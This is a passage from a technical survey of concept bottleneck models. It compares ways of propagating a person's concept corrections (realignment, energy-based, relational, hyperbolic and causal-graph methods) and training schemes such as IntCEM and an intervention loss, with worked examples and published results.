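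The percentages for label accuracy understate the benefit, because most labels are right with or without realignment. For the sequential model on CUB, the areas correspond to an average accuracy of about 87.9% without realignment and 89.7% with it. The model reaches only 93.9% when every concept is correct, so realignment closes about 30% of the gap between 87.9% and that maximum. This is substantial, but well below the 53% reduction in concept loss.

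One reason for the difference is that the concept loss falls whenever a correct prediction becomes more confident. Raising a concept's predicted probability from 0.7 to 0.99 cuts its loss by 97% but rarely changes the label. Another reason is that fixing more concepts won't help if a head already has enough evidence to identify the species.

Realignment also adds no information about the image, because it computes the revised concepts from the encoder's estimates and the person's answers, both of which the head already receives. It can only help a head that doesn't make full use of those inputs. This may be why the independent model gained less than the sequential one on CUB, even though both received the same revised concepts. The independent model's head was trained on true concept values, so it already responded better to corrections.

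In an extreme case on CUB, Sui and colleagues hid half of the concept predictions and let their model, ReCBM, fill them in from the rest. Concept accuracy rose from 58.0% in a version without relations between concepts to 91.5%, but label accuracy rose only from 66.2% to 67.3%. The visible half was enough to identify the species almost as well as the completed list.

### Searching for the values that fit best

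*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* treats a correction as a search for the concepts and label that best fit both the image and the person's answer. The model assigns an energy to every combination of image x, concepts c and label y. A low energy means that they fit together well. The total is a weighted sum of three parts:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y).

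A neural network computes each part. E_class measures how well the label fits the image, E_concept measures how well the concepts fit the image, and E_global measures how well the concepts fit the label and each other.

When a person corrects some concepts s, the remaining concepts u and the label have the probability

p(c_u, y | x, c_s) = exp(−E(x, c, y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible values of the remaining concepts and the label. After one correction on CUB, this sum has 2¹¹¹ × 200 terms, far too many to compute. The model therefore treats the concepts and the label as continuous values between 0 and 1, and adjusts them by gradient descent until the energy stops falling. It keeps the corrected concepts fixed and rounds the rest at the end. This finds one combination that fits well, though not necessarily the best one.

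The concept energy is a sum of separate terms, one per concept, so only the global energy links the concepts. This suits CUB because learning that the belly is yellow makes yellow warbler a better fit, which in turn makes a yellow breast a better fit.

Before any correction, the model got all 112 concepts right on 71.3% of CUB photographs, compared with 36.4% for a standard concept bottleneck model and 39.6% for a concept embedding model. The average accuracy per concept was nearly the same for all three (97.3%, 96.4% and 96.5%). As with the autoregressive model, representing dependence mainly helps the model get all the concepts right on the same photograph.

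After corrections, however, the energy-based model's label accuracy was lower than that of both other models, even though its concepts were more accurate at every level of correction. The paper attributes this to the strict bottlenecks of the other two models, which let a few correct concepts change the label. In the energy-based model, the class energy connects the image directly to the label, so it can still favour the wrong label after a correction. A correction can affect the label only through the global energy, which at test time has a hundredth of the weight of either the class or the concept energy. These weights are consistent with the result, but they do not prove that the link is weak, because the three energies may be on different scales.

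The energies also let a user calculate how likely one concept is given another, and the paper reports that these estimates differ from the true frequencies by only 0.0017 on average. That comparison tests whether the model has learned how concepts correlate across the dataset, not how they depend on each other within an image. The paper also conditions on the species and reports an average error of 0.0096 for the black-and-white warbler. But CUB's concept labels are set per species, so the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, and the model only has to learn which concepts the species has.

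### Relations that a person can read

In ReCBM, a person can directly read the matrices for co-occurrence, implication and exclusion, which training refines from their initial values. These are some of the strongest relations that Sui and colleagues report for CUB:

| Relation | Concepts | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Yellow belly and yellow primary colour | 0.971 |
| Co-occurrence | Yellow underparts and yellow primary colour | 0.971 |
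| Implication | Yellow forehead implies a bill shorter than the head | 0.919 |
| Exclusion | Small size and medium size | 0.987 |

To update a concept, ReCBM adds up the evidence for and against it from the other concepts. It weights each source by its reliability and by the strength of its relation to the concept. The proposed new probability is the evidence for the concept divided by the total evidence.

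For example, suppose a person confirms that the belly is yellow, but the encoder has wrongly predicted that the underparts are not, with an uncertainty of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. For simplicity, let each reliability weight be one minus the uncertainty, which gives 1 for the belly and 0.2 for the underparts. The evidence for a yellow primary colour is 0.971, and the evidence against it is 0.2 × 0.971 = 0.194. The proposed probability is therefore 0.971/1.165, or 0.83. With equal weights, it would be 0.5.

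The real weights also depend on whether a source agrees with its neighbours. Other learned gates let uncertain concepts change more, and keep confident ones near the encoder's prediction when related concepts provide little evidence. On CUB, the model repeats the update ten times.

When Sui and colleagues reversed half of the concept predictions on CUB and marked them as uncertain, the full model classified 40.1% of photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 0.3% without these gates and to 28.7% without the co-occurrence matrix. Removing the implication matrix lowered accuracy only to 38.6%, a drop smaller than the variation between runs.

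The implication matrix is directional, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of one-sided relations. In the published formula, a yellow forehead counts as evidence for a short bill, and a forehead that is not yellow counts equally strongly against one. If a yellow forehead implies a short bill, then a long bill implies a forehead that is not yellow, but the matrix entry has no effect in that direction.

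Unusually, ReCBM lets a person mark a prediction as unreliable without giving the right value. The model then relies on related concepts. In the experiments, concept and label accuracy rose as the person marked more of the wrong predictions. This could be useful when, for example, a branch hides a bird's belly and the person can tell that the prediction is unreliable but doesn't know the right value.

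Sui and colleagues did not report ordinary intervention curves, but in their closest experiment they took correctly classified photographs and reversed the concepts most likely to change the label to a chosen alternative. On CUB, reversing one concept produced the alternative label in 18.4% of cases, reversing three in 48.6%, and reversing five in 80.1%. A single change usually wasn't enough, even with propagation and a careful choice of concept. This test is harsher than a real correction, though, because the new values contradict the image.

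### From general concepts to specific ones

Some relations between concepts follow from their meanings. For example, a photograph with no animal in it has no dog in it. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) uses a geometric representation of such hierarchies to pass corrections from general concepts to specific ones.

Their method starts from an existing model that places images and text in hyperbolic space, where the available volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin. This leaves enough room for a tree whose branches keep dividing. General concepts lie near the origin and specific ones further out. Each concept has a cone that opens away from the origin, and the cone for "animal" should contain the point for "dog". The cone's half-angle is

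ω = arcsin(a / r),

where r is the norm of the concept's embedding and a is a constant, about 0.25 with the paper's settings. A concept with a norm of 0.27 therefore has a half-angle of about 70°, while one with a norm of 0.5 has a half-angle of about 30°. An image activates a concept if it lies far enough inside the concept's cone.

When a person switches a concept off, the model also switches off every concept inside its cone. A fixed boundary for the cone would not work well across levels of the hierarchy, so Uyterlinde and colleagues adjust it with a linear rule they derived from 10,000 pairs of words in WordNet, a lexical database. Propagating the change needs no training, and only the linear label head has to learn from the new dataset.

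They tested the method on misclassified images by switching off concepts that contributed to the wrong label and were absent from the image. It corrected the label in 19% more cases than a model based on ordinary cosine similarity. However, the two models also calculate concept activations differently, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from propagation. Adding WordNet's hierarchy to the ordinary model made no measurable difference, but this was a weak test, because none of the concepts that contributed most had any children in WordNet.

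Uyterlinde and colleagues describe the concept activations as hierarchically consistent by construction, but they measured many inconsistencies. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, the parent concept was active for 84% of active child concepts at the most lenient setting and 17% at the strictest. The ordinary model did worse, with 63% and 8%.

The method also doesn't address the main problem on CUB. A yellow belly and a yellow breast are correlated, but neither is a more general version of the other, so switching one off should leave the other unchanged. Uyterlinde and colleagues acknowledge that text-based hierarchies are poorly suited to such fine-grained visual attributes.

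### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the concepts and how much of the original model they replace.

| Method | Assumption about dependence | Role of order | New training | Can a person inspect the dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | None | Fixed order of prediction; late corrections need reweighting | Encoder and head | Only by testing the model |
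| Realignment | The encoder's outputs and the corrections contain enough information | Works best with the order of corrections used in training | Small added network | Only by testing the network |
| Energy-based | One network links all concepts and the label | None, apart from effects of the search | Whole model | Through calculated probabilities |
| ReCBM | Pairwise relations, with the same strengths for every image | None | Whole model | Yes, in three matrices |
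| Hyperbolic | Concepts form a hierarchy | None | Label head only, given a hyperbolic image-text model | Yes, as a list of each concept's descendants |

Realignment is the easiest to add to an existing concept bottleneck model, and it has the clearest evidence of reducing the number of corrections. The autoregressive model is more flexible and uses the image when it updates the other concepts, but it is slow. The energy-based model is hard to recommend when the aim is to correct the label.

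The published results don't support a full ranking of these methods. Sui and colleagues compared ReCBM with a stochastic concept bottleneck model and several others, but not with realignment, the autoregressive model or the energy-based model. Uyterlinde and colleagues used different datasets and a different kind of correction.

A relation can be easy to read and still be unreliable. The rule that a yellow forehead implies a short bill is easy to understand, but it reflects which species happen to be in CUB. A yellow forehead doesn't cause a short bill, and the rule could fail on birds from another continent. A person can at least notice and question such a rule in ReCBM's matrices, whereas a realignment network could learn the same association without anyone seeing it.

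## Corrections as evidence and corrections as causal changes

Some concepts are related but not causally, such as a yellow forehead and a short bill. Whether correcting one should change a model's prediction of the other depends on what the correction means. Corrections are usually called "interventions", a term that in causal theory means changing something in the world. But a person who corrects a concept is usually reporting what is already true of the image.

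If the correction is evidence, the model should compute P(cⱼ | x, cᵢ = v), the probability of concept j given the image x and the report that concept i has the value v. This can change the model's predictions for the causes of cᵢ, its effects, and any other effects of the same causes.

If the correction is a causal change, the model should compute P(cⱼ | do(cᵢ = v)). Judea Pearl's do-operator means that someone sets cᵢ to v regardless of what would normally determine it. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, this removes every arrow into cᵢ, so only the direct and indirect effects of cᵢ can change.

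### Two signs with one cause

Heart failure can cause fluid around the lungs and fine lines at their edges, and both signs are visible on a chest x-ray. Suppose an x-ray shows an enlarged heart but is too blurred lower down to show either sign clearly, and the probability of heart failure is 0.4. Each sign has a probability of 0.8 if the patient has heart failure and 0.1 if not, independently of the other sign. The overall probability of each sign is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38, so the model marks both as absent.

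A radiologist now reports that there is fluid. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of heart failure rises to 0.32/0.38 = 0.84, and the probability of the lines rises to 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.69. Correcting one misread sign has raised the probability of the other, although neither sign causes the other.

Next, a doctor asks what would happen if the fluid were removed, for example by draining it with a needle. Draining the fluid doesn't treat the heart, so neither probability should fall.

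| What happens | Heart failure | Fine lines |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| The radiologist reports fluid | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| The radiologist reports no fluid | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The radiologist reports fluid, then a doctor drains it | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The stochastic concept bottleneck model uses Gaussian conditioning, which treats every correction as evidence. If the logits of the two signs have a positive covariance, reporting fluid raises the probability of the lines, as it should. But if the doctor enters "no fluid" to represent the drained patient, the model lowers the probability of the lines, even though draining the fluid gives no evidence about the heart. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it cannot represent which concept causes the other.

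The opposite mistake is to apply the do-operator to the radiologist's report. Heart failure then stays at 0.40 and the lines at 0.38, so the correction marks fluid as present but updates nothing else.

### A graph of the model's own reasoning

*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) separates the two operations. A "ground-truth intervention" is an ordinary correction, while a "do-intervention" sets a variable to a chosen value and removes the arrows pointing into it. In the paper's model, however, both kinds change only the variables further down the graph, so correcting an effect never changes the estimate of its cause.

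The model learns its graph from the concept and task labels. It starts with a weight for each ordered pair of variables, based on how much uncertainty about one remains once the other is known. Training adjusts these weights together with the rest of the network, drops the weak ones and penalises cycles. Another version takes the graph from a separate causal discovery algorithm, which was too slow for CIFAR-10.

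Dominici and colleagues stress that the learned graph describes how the model makes predictions, not how the world works. A model could accurately predict smoking from lung cancer and then heart attacks from smoking, even though the first arrow is backwards. In the x-ray example, the effect of a correction would depend on the learned graph. Reporting fluid can raise the predicted probabilities of heart failure and lines if the arrows run from fluid to heart failure to lines, but it raises neither if they run from heart failure to each sign.

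The learned causal directions may not be stable. In one published graph for CelebA, "attractive" leads directly to "wearing lipstick". In a published counterfactual for the same dataset, adding lipstick changes a face from "not attractive" to "attractive". An acyclic graph cannot contain both effects, so the examples presumably come from different versions or training runs.

Dominici and colleagues corrected a variable's ancestors in the graph and measured accuracy on the variables they had not corrected. On CelebA, the new model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points after seven corrections. A standard concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model reached a similar gain only after every concept had its true value. Before correction, the new model was slightly less accurate than the other two on CelebA (78.2%, against 79.0% and 79.2%) and slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10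 (93.3%, against 92.2% and 92.0%).

Part of this advantage comes from the test's design, because the two comparison models cannot update uncorrected concepts. The experiment shows that propagation helps, but we would need a comparison with Gaussian conditioning or realignment to know whether a graph helps more than other propagation methods.

The graph has a clearer benefit for do-interventions. Dominici and colleagues fixed the variables on every path between a cause and its effect, then changed the cause. None of the original effect remained in their model, but 97.8% of it remained in the standard model on CelebA, because each concept there connects directly to the label. Their model's result follows from its design, but it is useful for someone who wants to guarantee that an attribute has no influence.

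### A graph checked against background knowledge

The causally reliable concept bottleneck model is meant to match causes in the world. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, build its graph in two stages. First, a causal discovery algorithm looks for a graph that fits the concept labels, leaving an edge undirected if the data don't determine its direction. A language model then reads retrieved documents and either gives each undirected edge a direction or deletes it. It answers each query ten times, and the method uses the most frequent answer.

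The image determines the concepts at the top of the graph. Every other concept is a weighted sum of its direct causes, with weights that a small network computes for each image. After a correction, the model recomputes only the concepts below the corrected one.

De Felice and colleagues checked the method on five networks whose true graphs are known. The table shows how many edges it got wrong.

| Network | True edges | Mistakes after discovery | Mistakes after the language model |
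|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (protein signalling) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Insurance | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped most on Sachs, where the documents it could search apparently included the paper that introduced the network. It barely helped on the two largest networks, where there is about one mistake for every three true edges.

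The intervention tests used these five networks as well as coloured digits, CelebA, chest x-rays and a version of CUB with new concepts that add deeper causal relations. De Felice and colleagues measured average accuracy after corrections on the variables further down the graph, including the label. Their model generally gained more from fewer corrections than the standard, embedding and stochastic models. They say it did better than the stochastic model because the stochastic model also changes concepts that are only spuriously correlated with the corrected one.

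An experiment with coloured digits, in which models must tell whether a digit is odd or even, illustrates spurious correlation. All odd digits are green in training, but all even digits are green at test time. Causal discovery drew an edge between colour and parity, and the language model deleted it. All the models still failed on the test images before correction, because their encoders had learned the colour shortcut. Correcting the digit's number raised the causal model's accuracy to about 90%, the largest gain of any model.

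This is good evidence for deleting the edge but provides little evidence about propagation. A digit's number fully determines its parity, so nothing has to pass through other concepts. The causal model did better because its parity calculation ignores colour, while the other models still receive the misleading colour as an input.

Another experiment does test a causal effect. De Felice and colleagues invented a hiring rule for CelebA in which a biased manager counts attractive people as qualified. They then fixed the value of "qualified" and measured how much "attractive" still affected "should be hired". The effect fell to zero in the causal model. In the stochastic model it fell from 30.9% to 14.8%, and in a standard model with a linear head it rose from 12.3% to 21.9%.

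### A circuit built from a known graph

In *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2026) assume that the causal graph is known. They drew the graph for CelebA by hand. They use the graph to build a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes exact probabilities. A separate neural network estimates each concept from the image.

After a correction, the model combines two distributions over the concepts a. One is the neural network's estimate with the corrected value filled in, which uses the image but doesn't propagate the correction. The other comes from applying the do-operator in the circuit, which propagates the correction but ignores the image. The combination is a weighted geometric mean:

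p(a | x) ∝ p_network(a | x)^(1−α) × p_circuit(a)^α.

In one dataset, each image shows two handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The second digit is one higher than the first in 80% of images (with 0 following 9), and the other nine digits share the remaining 20%. Suppose a person corrects the first digit to 3, and the network assigns a probability of 0.1 to the second digit being 4 and 0.6 to it being 7. With α = 0.3, the model still rates 7 as slightly more likely than 4. With α = 0.9, it rates 4 as about 21 times as likely as 7.

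On ordinary test images, all the models Chen and Zhao compared performed similarly, although theirs led on the digits after any number of corrections. The differences were much larger on images rotated by 180 degrees. Rotation reduced concept accuracy before correction from over 92% to below 20% on the digits, and from over 85% to about 50% on CelebA. Their model then beat the next best by 23% after one correction on the digits and by 24% after two on CelebA. It also did best after corrections when small adversarial changes to the pixels misled the network. Each result is an average over three runs.

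The rotated digits suit this model unusually well. Rotation made the images almost useless but left the relation between the digits unchanged. Someone who knew the first digit but never looked at the image could get the sum right about 80% of the time by assuming that the second digit is one higher. Accordingly, accuracy on rotated images rose steadily as α increased, whereas on ordinary images it peaked at α = 0.3.

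The formula gives a worse result when a person corrects an effect. Suppose 5% of patients in the training data have heart failure. With α = 0.3, reporting fluid in the x-ray example lowers the probability of heart failure from 0.40 to 0.23 and the probability of the lines from 0.38 to 0.33. The circuit pulls the estimates towards base rates that don't account for the enlarged heart, and the do-operator prevents the fluid from raising those base rates.

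### Whether a correction is ever a causal change

De Felice and colleagues describe a correction as a special case of a causal change, in which the new value is the true one. Chen and Zhao likewise aim to compute what happens when a concept is set to its true value, and they distinguish this from a counterfactual question, which is about a value the concept does not have.

This special case, in which the correction sets a concept to its true value, supports treating the correction as evidence. If a patient already has fluid around the lungs, setting "fluid" to "present" doesn't change the heart or the lines, only what we know about them. Even a causal model should therefore use the fact that the value is true, and it then gives the same answer as ordinary conditioning.

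Experiments can easily miss the difference, because the two readings agree when a person corrects causes before effects. Suppose the corrected concepts s include all of their own causes in the graph. Ordinary conditioning divides the joint probability of all the concepts by

P(s) = Π P(cᵢ | causes of cᵢ),

where the product runs over the corrected concepts. These are the same factors that the do-operator removes, so the results are identical. De Felice and colleagues and Chen and Zhao both corrected concepts from the top of the graph down. Their results therefore cannot show that the causal reading is better than the evidential one.

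People may often correct effects before causes. A radiologist can see fluid and lines on an x-ray but has to infer heart failure from them. A causal graph is still useful if the model infers causes from effects as well as effects from causes. Chen and Zhao's circuit can already compute ordinary conditional probabilities exactly, so it would not need a different graph.

The causal reading is right when a user asks about a treatment or wants to block an attribute's influence, as in the hiring example. An interface could offer "this value is wrong" and "what if this value were different?" as separate commands.

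### What a wrong graph costs

*Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020), which is not about concept bottleneck models, warns that defining a graph requires great care because causal conclusions depend on it. In a concept model, a missing edge stops a useful correction from spreading, and a false edge can spread a correction to an unrelated concept.

A reversed edge in the causal graph matters much more when corrections are treated as causal changes than as evidence. "Heart failure causes fluid" and "fluid causes heart failure" can describe the same joint probabilities, so conditioning gives the same result with either graph. Under the do-operator, the two graphs give opposite predictions about whether draining the fluid would help the heart. Treating corrections as evidence therefore avoids the hardest part of causal discovery, which is finding the edge directions that the data don't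 determine.

Accuracy before correction may not reveal a bad graph. De Felice and colleagues found that their model predicted the task about equally well with the learned graph and the true one. In Chen and Zhao's model, the risk grows with α, since at α = 0.9 the circuit has nine times the neural network's weight in the exponent.

### Correlations that hold only in the training data

De Felice and colleagues are right that a model shouldn't propagate corrections through every correlation. If odd digits are green in training but even digits are green at test time, correcting a colour to green and then raising the probability of "odd" makes the prediction worse. Gaussian conditioning would make this mistake because it learns its covariance from the training data.

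But a correlation can be reliable without either concept causing the other. Fluid and lines on an x-ray will stay correlated in a new hospital as long as heart failure still causes both, although the strength of the correlation depends on how common heart failure is. A model that updates only the effects of the corrected concept would ignore this correlation. A better approach is to keep the causal relations, adjust the base rate of heart failure for the new hospital, and condition on the correction.

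The same problem arises with birds, where the species is the natural common cause of a yellow belly and a yellow breast. Chen and Zhao rule out this cause by assuming that the label never causes a concept, and they also assume that the graph has no hidden common causes. Their graph would need a direct arrow between the belly and the breast, or another concept that causes both, to pass a correction from one to the other.

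None of these experiments tests what happens when the relation between two signs of a common cause changes after training. Chen and Zhao changed the images but kept the relations between the concepts in their graphs. De Felice and colleagues changed a relation in their coloured digits, but it was a spurious one between colour and parity. A more informative test would make heart failure rarer in the test data, correct one sign, and compare how well each model updates the other sign.

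## Training a model to expect corrections

Gaussian conditioning, realignment and causal graphs make a correction more effective by updating the other concepts. A model can also learn to make better use of the corrected concept itself. During training, some predicted concepts are replaced with their true values, and the model is penalised if it still predicts the wrong label. This training doesn't propagate corrections, so correcting the colour of a bird's belly leaves the predicted colour of its breast unchanged, but it may affect the predicted label more.

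Without this training, the label head normally trains on either the encoder's concept estimates or the true values, but never on both together. When a person corrects 5 of the 28 concept groups on CUB, the head therefore receives a mixture of the two, which it was not trained on.

Simulating corrections during training can increase the weight a linear head gives a concept. Suppose a concept is present in half the images, the label is 1 exactly when it is present, and the encoder gets it wrong 30% of the time, whether or not it is present. A linear head fitted by least squares to the encoder's hard estimates gives the concept a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Correcting a random quarter of the training values lowers the error rate to 22.5% and raises the weight to 0.55. A head trained only on true values has a weight of 1.

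A corrected 1 and a predicted 1 are the same input to the head, so it has to use the same weight for both. The best weight for uncorrected images is still 0.4, so training on corrections can make predictions on those images worse.

Concept embedding models have more freedom. With a linear head, correcting a concept from p̂ to 1 changes a species' score by

(1 − p̂) w · (c⁺ − c⁻),

where w contains that species' weights for the concept's embedding. The network computes c⁺ and c⁻ from the image, so training can widen the gap between them in whatever direction favours the right species. In a standard model with probabilities, the gap is always 1.

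### Random corrections

The 2022 paper that introduced concept embedding models used a training procedure called RandInt, which simulates corrections by setting each concept to its true value with a probability of 25%.

Espinosa Zarlenga found that CEMs trained without this step benefit much less from corrections. On CUB with all 112 concepts, corrections still raised accuracy, but by much less than in other models. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, corrections did not raise accuracy at all, whereas a CEM trained with RandInt kept improving as more concepts were corrected.

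RandInt is a crude imitation of how a person makes corrections, though. If it draws each of the 112 concepts independently, it corrects about 28 of them per image and almost never fewer than 14. A person would probably stop after two or three. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, also object that RandInt penalises a wrong label equally however many concepts have been corrected, so training does not specifically reward the model for improving as it gets more help. RandInt also treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected, which is unrealistic if people choose concepts with any care.

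### Simulating a sequence of corrections

Their alternative is the intervention-aware concept embedding model, or IntCEM. It has the same structure as a CEM, plus a small network that picks the next concept to correct. For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Correct each group of concepts with a probability of 25%, which gives the starting list.
2. Draw a number T between 1 and a maximum that grows from 2 to 6 as training proceeds.
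3. Correct T more groups one at a time, letting the small network pick each one.
4. Predict the label from the starting list and again from the final list.

The loss for the label combines both predictions:

L_pred = [CE(y, ŷ_start) + γ^T CE(y, ŷ_end)] / (1 + γ^T).

CE is the cross-entropy, y is the true label, and γ is a scaling factor, usually 1.1. With γ = 1.1, the final prediction has 52% of the weight after one correction and 64% after six, so the loss penalizes a mistake more after a longer sequence of corrections. The full objective adds the usual concept loss and a loss that trains the small network.

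On CUB, the starting list already contains about seven corrected groups on average, so L_pred compares a prediction made after some corrections with one made after more. This may explain why IntCEM's results barely changed for values of γ between 0.5 and 2, even though at 0.5 the final prediction after six corrections has less than 2% of the weight.

The table compares the two models before any test-time correction. The concept score is the ROC-AUC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% if every image with a concept gets a higher probability than every image without it. In the digit tasks, the model predicts whether twelve handwritten digits sum to at least 30. The label score for these tasks is also an ROC-AUC.

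| Task | CEM, label | IntCEM, label | CEM, concepts | IntCEM, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 79.0% | 78.0% | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| CUB, 22 concepts | 75.5% | 74.7% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| CelebA, 6 concepts | 31.0% | 38.1% | 85.3% | 88.3% |
| Digits, all 12 labelled | 90.1% | 92.1% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Digits, 8 of 12 labelled | 86.6% | 89.4% | 87.0% | 87.1% |

IntCEM loses about one percentage point of label accuracy on the bird tasks and gains on the others. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave more weight to the loss for the small network, both concept and label accuracy on CUB fell further. They suggest that a model that can rely on corrections has less need to be accurate without them.

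On CUB and CelebA, correcting a random quarter of the concepts raised IntCEM's accuracy by about 10%, moving it ahead of every other model in the comparison. After many corrections in random order, it also beat a CEM whose corrections came from an oracle that knows the right label and picks the most helpful concept at each step. Their order therefore cannot explain the whole gain, and IntCEM itself must respond better to corrections.

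The simulated sequences seem to be part of the reason. A version of IntCEM trained on randomly chosen sequences responded less well to corrections than one trained on sequences the small network picked. Limiting each sequence to one correction also slowed the improvement at test time.

On CUB, IntCEM took about four hours to train, compared with two for a CEM. An epoch took 65 seconds for IntCEM and 41 for a CEM, and IntCEM needed 224 epochs on average instead of 174, although the number of epochs varied a lot between runs. Corrections at test time take no longer than in an ordinary CEM.

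The method also depends on embeddings. On CUB with 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied the same loss to joint models that represent each concept by one number. It did not help when the numbers were probabilities, and when they were logits it helped only after many corrections, with results that varied widely between runs. They point out that overwriting a number with a constant stops the label loss from training the encoder through that concept. In a CEM, the correction selects c⁺ or c⁻, both of which the encoder produces, so the loss can still improve them.

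### Correcting every concept at once

A cheaper method adds one term to the training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the label when every concept has its true value:

L_int = E[ CE(y, f(g(x | C := c))) ].

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after all the concepts have been corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes this loss for any concept-based model. It needs only one more pass through the label head, and it increased a CEM's training time by about 10%.

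For a standard model, independent training is the limiting case in which the weight on L_int is so large that the other terms stop mattering. Adding L_int to a joint model with a moderate weight gives a compromise between joint and independent training.

Training on fully corrected lists can help even after two or three corrections because, if the head is linear, each correction contributes independently. For a given image, correcting a concept adds the same amount to the gap between the right species' score and a rival's, whichever other concepts are already correct. If correcting all k concepts widens the gap by D, correcting m of them at random widens it by mD/k on average, so a larger D helps at every stage. But L_int doesn't affect how D is divided among the concepts, so it doesn't train the model to respond especially strongly to the first few corrections.

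Espinosa Zarlenga tested the loss on models that had not responded to corrections on CUB with 22 concepts. One was a hybrid model, whose head receives the 22 concepts and 500 extra values with no assigned meaning. Corrections improved this model's accuracy substantially when it was trained with L_int but not when it was trained without it, and its accuracy before correction stayed high. CEMs trained without RandInt and joint models with logits also began to respond to corrections.

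Espinosa Zarlenga also took an ordinary network with no concept loss, assigned a concept to each of 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer, and overwrote these neurons with the true concept values when computing L_int. After training, the network responded to corrections of these neurons. The neurons had also learned to predict their concepts, with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8%, although no part of the loss directly rewarded this.

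### Benign and harmful leakage

The hybrid model relies heavily on leakage, which many researchers consider a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the concept list is incomplete. If "scales" is missing from a list of animal attributes, a model that passes on only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles.

The paper calls leakage benign if each concept's representation Ĉᵢ can be split into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it does not change, and two conditions hold. R stands for all the remainders together, C for the true concepts, and the subscript −i for every concept except i.

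- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain all the information about the label that the image has and the true concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that a correction changes adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

The paper does not formally define harmful leakage, but it can be understood as leakage that breaks one of these conditions. For example, a joint model may encode a hint about the species in the same number that represents "yellow belly", so a person who corrects that number also erases the hint.

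L_int encourages sufficiency. With a sufficiently flexible head, the lowest loss the model can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label once C and R are known:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The data determine H(Y | C), so the model can lower the loss only by storing more useful information in R. This derivation assumes that corrections already separate C from R. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises, but does not prove, that localisation occurs because using a corrected value where it appears is simpler than copying the same information elsewhere, and neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions.

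Localisation also requires very little when concepts are redundant. If a yellow belly and a yellow breast always occur together, neither adds information about the label once the other is known, so I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ) is zero for both. A model can then meet the condition even if correcting the belly alone has almost no effect on the label. Benign leakage is therefore compatible with the weak response that correlated concepts cause. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that, more generally, no property of the representations can guarantee a response to corrections, because the response also depends on the head.

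Other researchers want less leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) developed separate scores for leakage about the task and leakage between concepts. They found that CEMs leak information about other concepts, in addition to the task information they carry by design. They also give guidelines for reducing leakage to improve interpretability.

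Espinosa Zarlenga replies that leaky models do well on the usual measures of interpretability. On CUB with 22 concepts, the hybrid model trained with L_int classified 73.3% of birds correctly before correction, compared with 47.6% for an independent model. It predicted concepts almost as well as the independent model did. For each species, the two models' heads shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, about as many as two independent models trained from different random seeds (4.5). Without L_int, the overlap was 2.0.

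This is good evidence that the loss makes the head use the named concepts, but weaker evidence that a person can understand the predictions. The five largest weights do not show how much 500 smaller ones contribute together. The extra values also have no fixed scale, so a small weight can still have a large effect. The hybrid model's lead of 26 points must come largely from information that the 22 concepts do not express. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also detected more leakage in IntCEM than in CEMs or standard models. They suggest the leakage may be a healthy by-product of richer representations, but say its consequences need further study.

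### Combining training with propagation

The residual SCBM combines Gaussian conditioning with a version of L_int. For each training image, the model sets all the concepts to their true values, updates the residual variables by Gaussian conditioning, and predicts the label from the result. The error in this prediction is added to the usual loss with a weight of 1.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* tests this loss on CUB with 22 concepts by training the model with and without it, using either 20 or 500 residual variables.

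| Residual variables | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Label accuracy rises with corrections | Rises more strongly |
| 500 | Hardly changes | Rises about as strongly as with 20 |

Gaussian conditioning improved predictions of the named concepts at a similar rate in all four cases, but in the model with 500 residual variables and no extra loss, this had almost no effect on the label. Propagating corrections between concepts is therefore not enough to correct the label if the head has learned to rely on other information. With the extra loss, this model eventually did better than a linear classifier given the 22 true concepts, so it was combining the corrections with information from the residual variables.

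The loss did not reduce accuracy before correction. With 20 residual variables, accuracy on CUB with 22 concepts was 68.2% with the loss and 64.4% without it. On AwA2 with 9 concepts, accuracy was nearly the same with and without the loss. These are averages over only three runs, and the paper reports the test with 500 variables on just one dataset.

Singhi and colleagues added realignment to an IntCEM, which had already trained on corrections. On CUB, reducing the concept loss from 0.5 to 0.1 took 20 corrections without realignment and 11 with it. Realignment also improved label accuracy, but by less.

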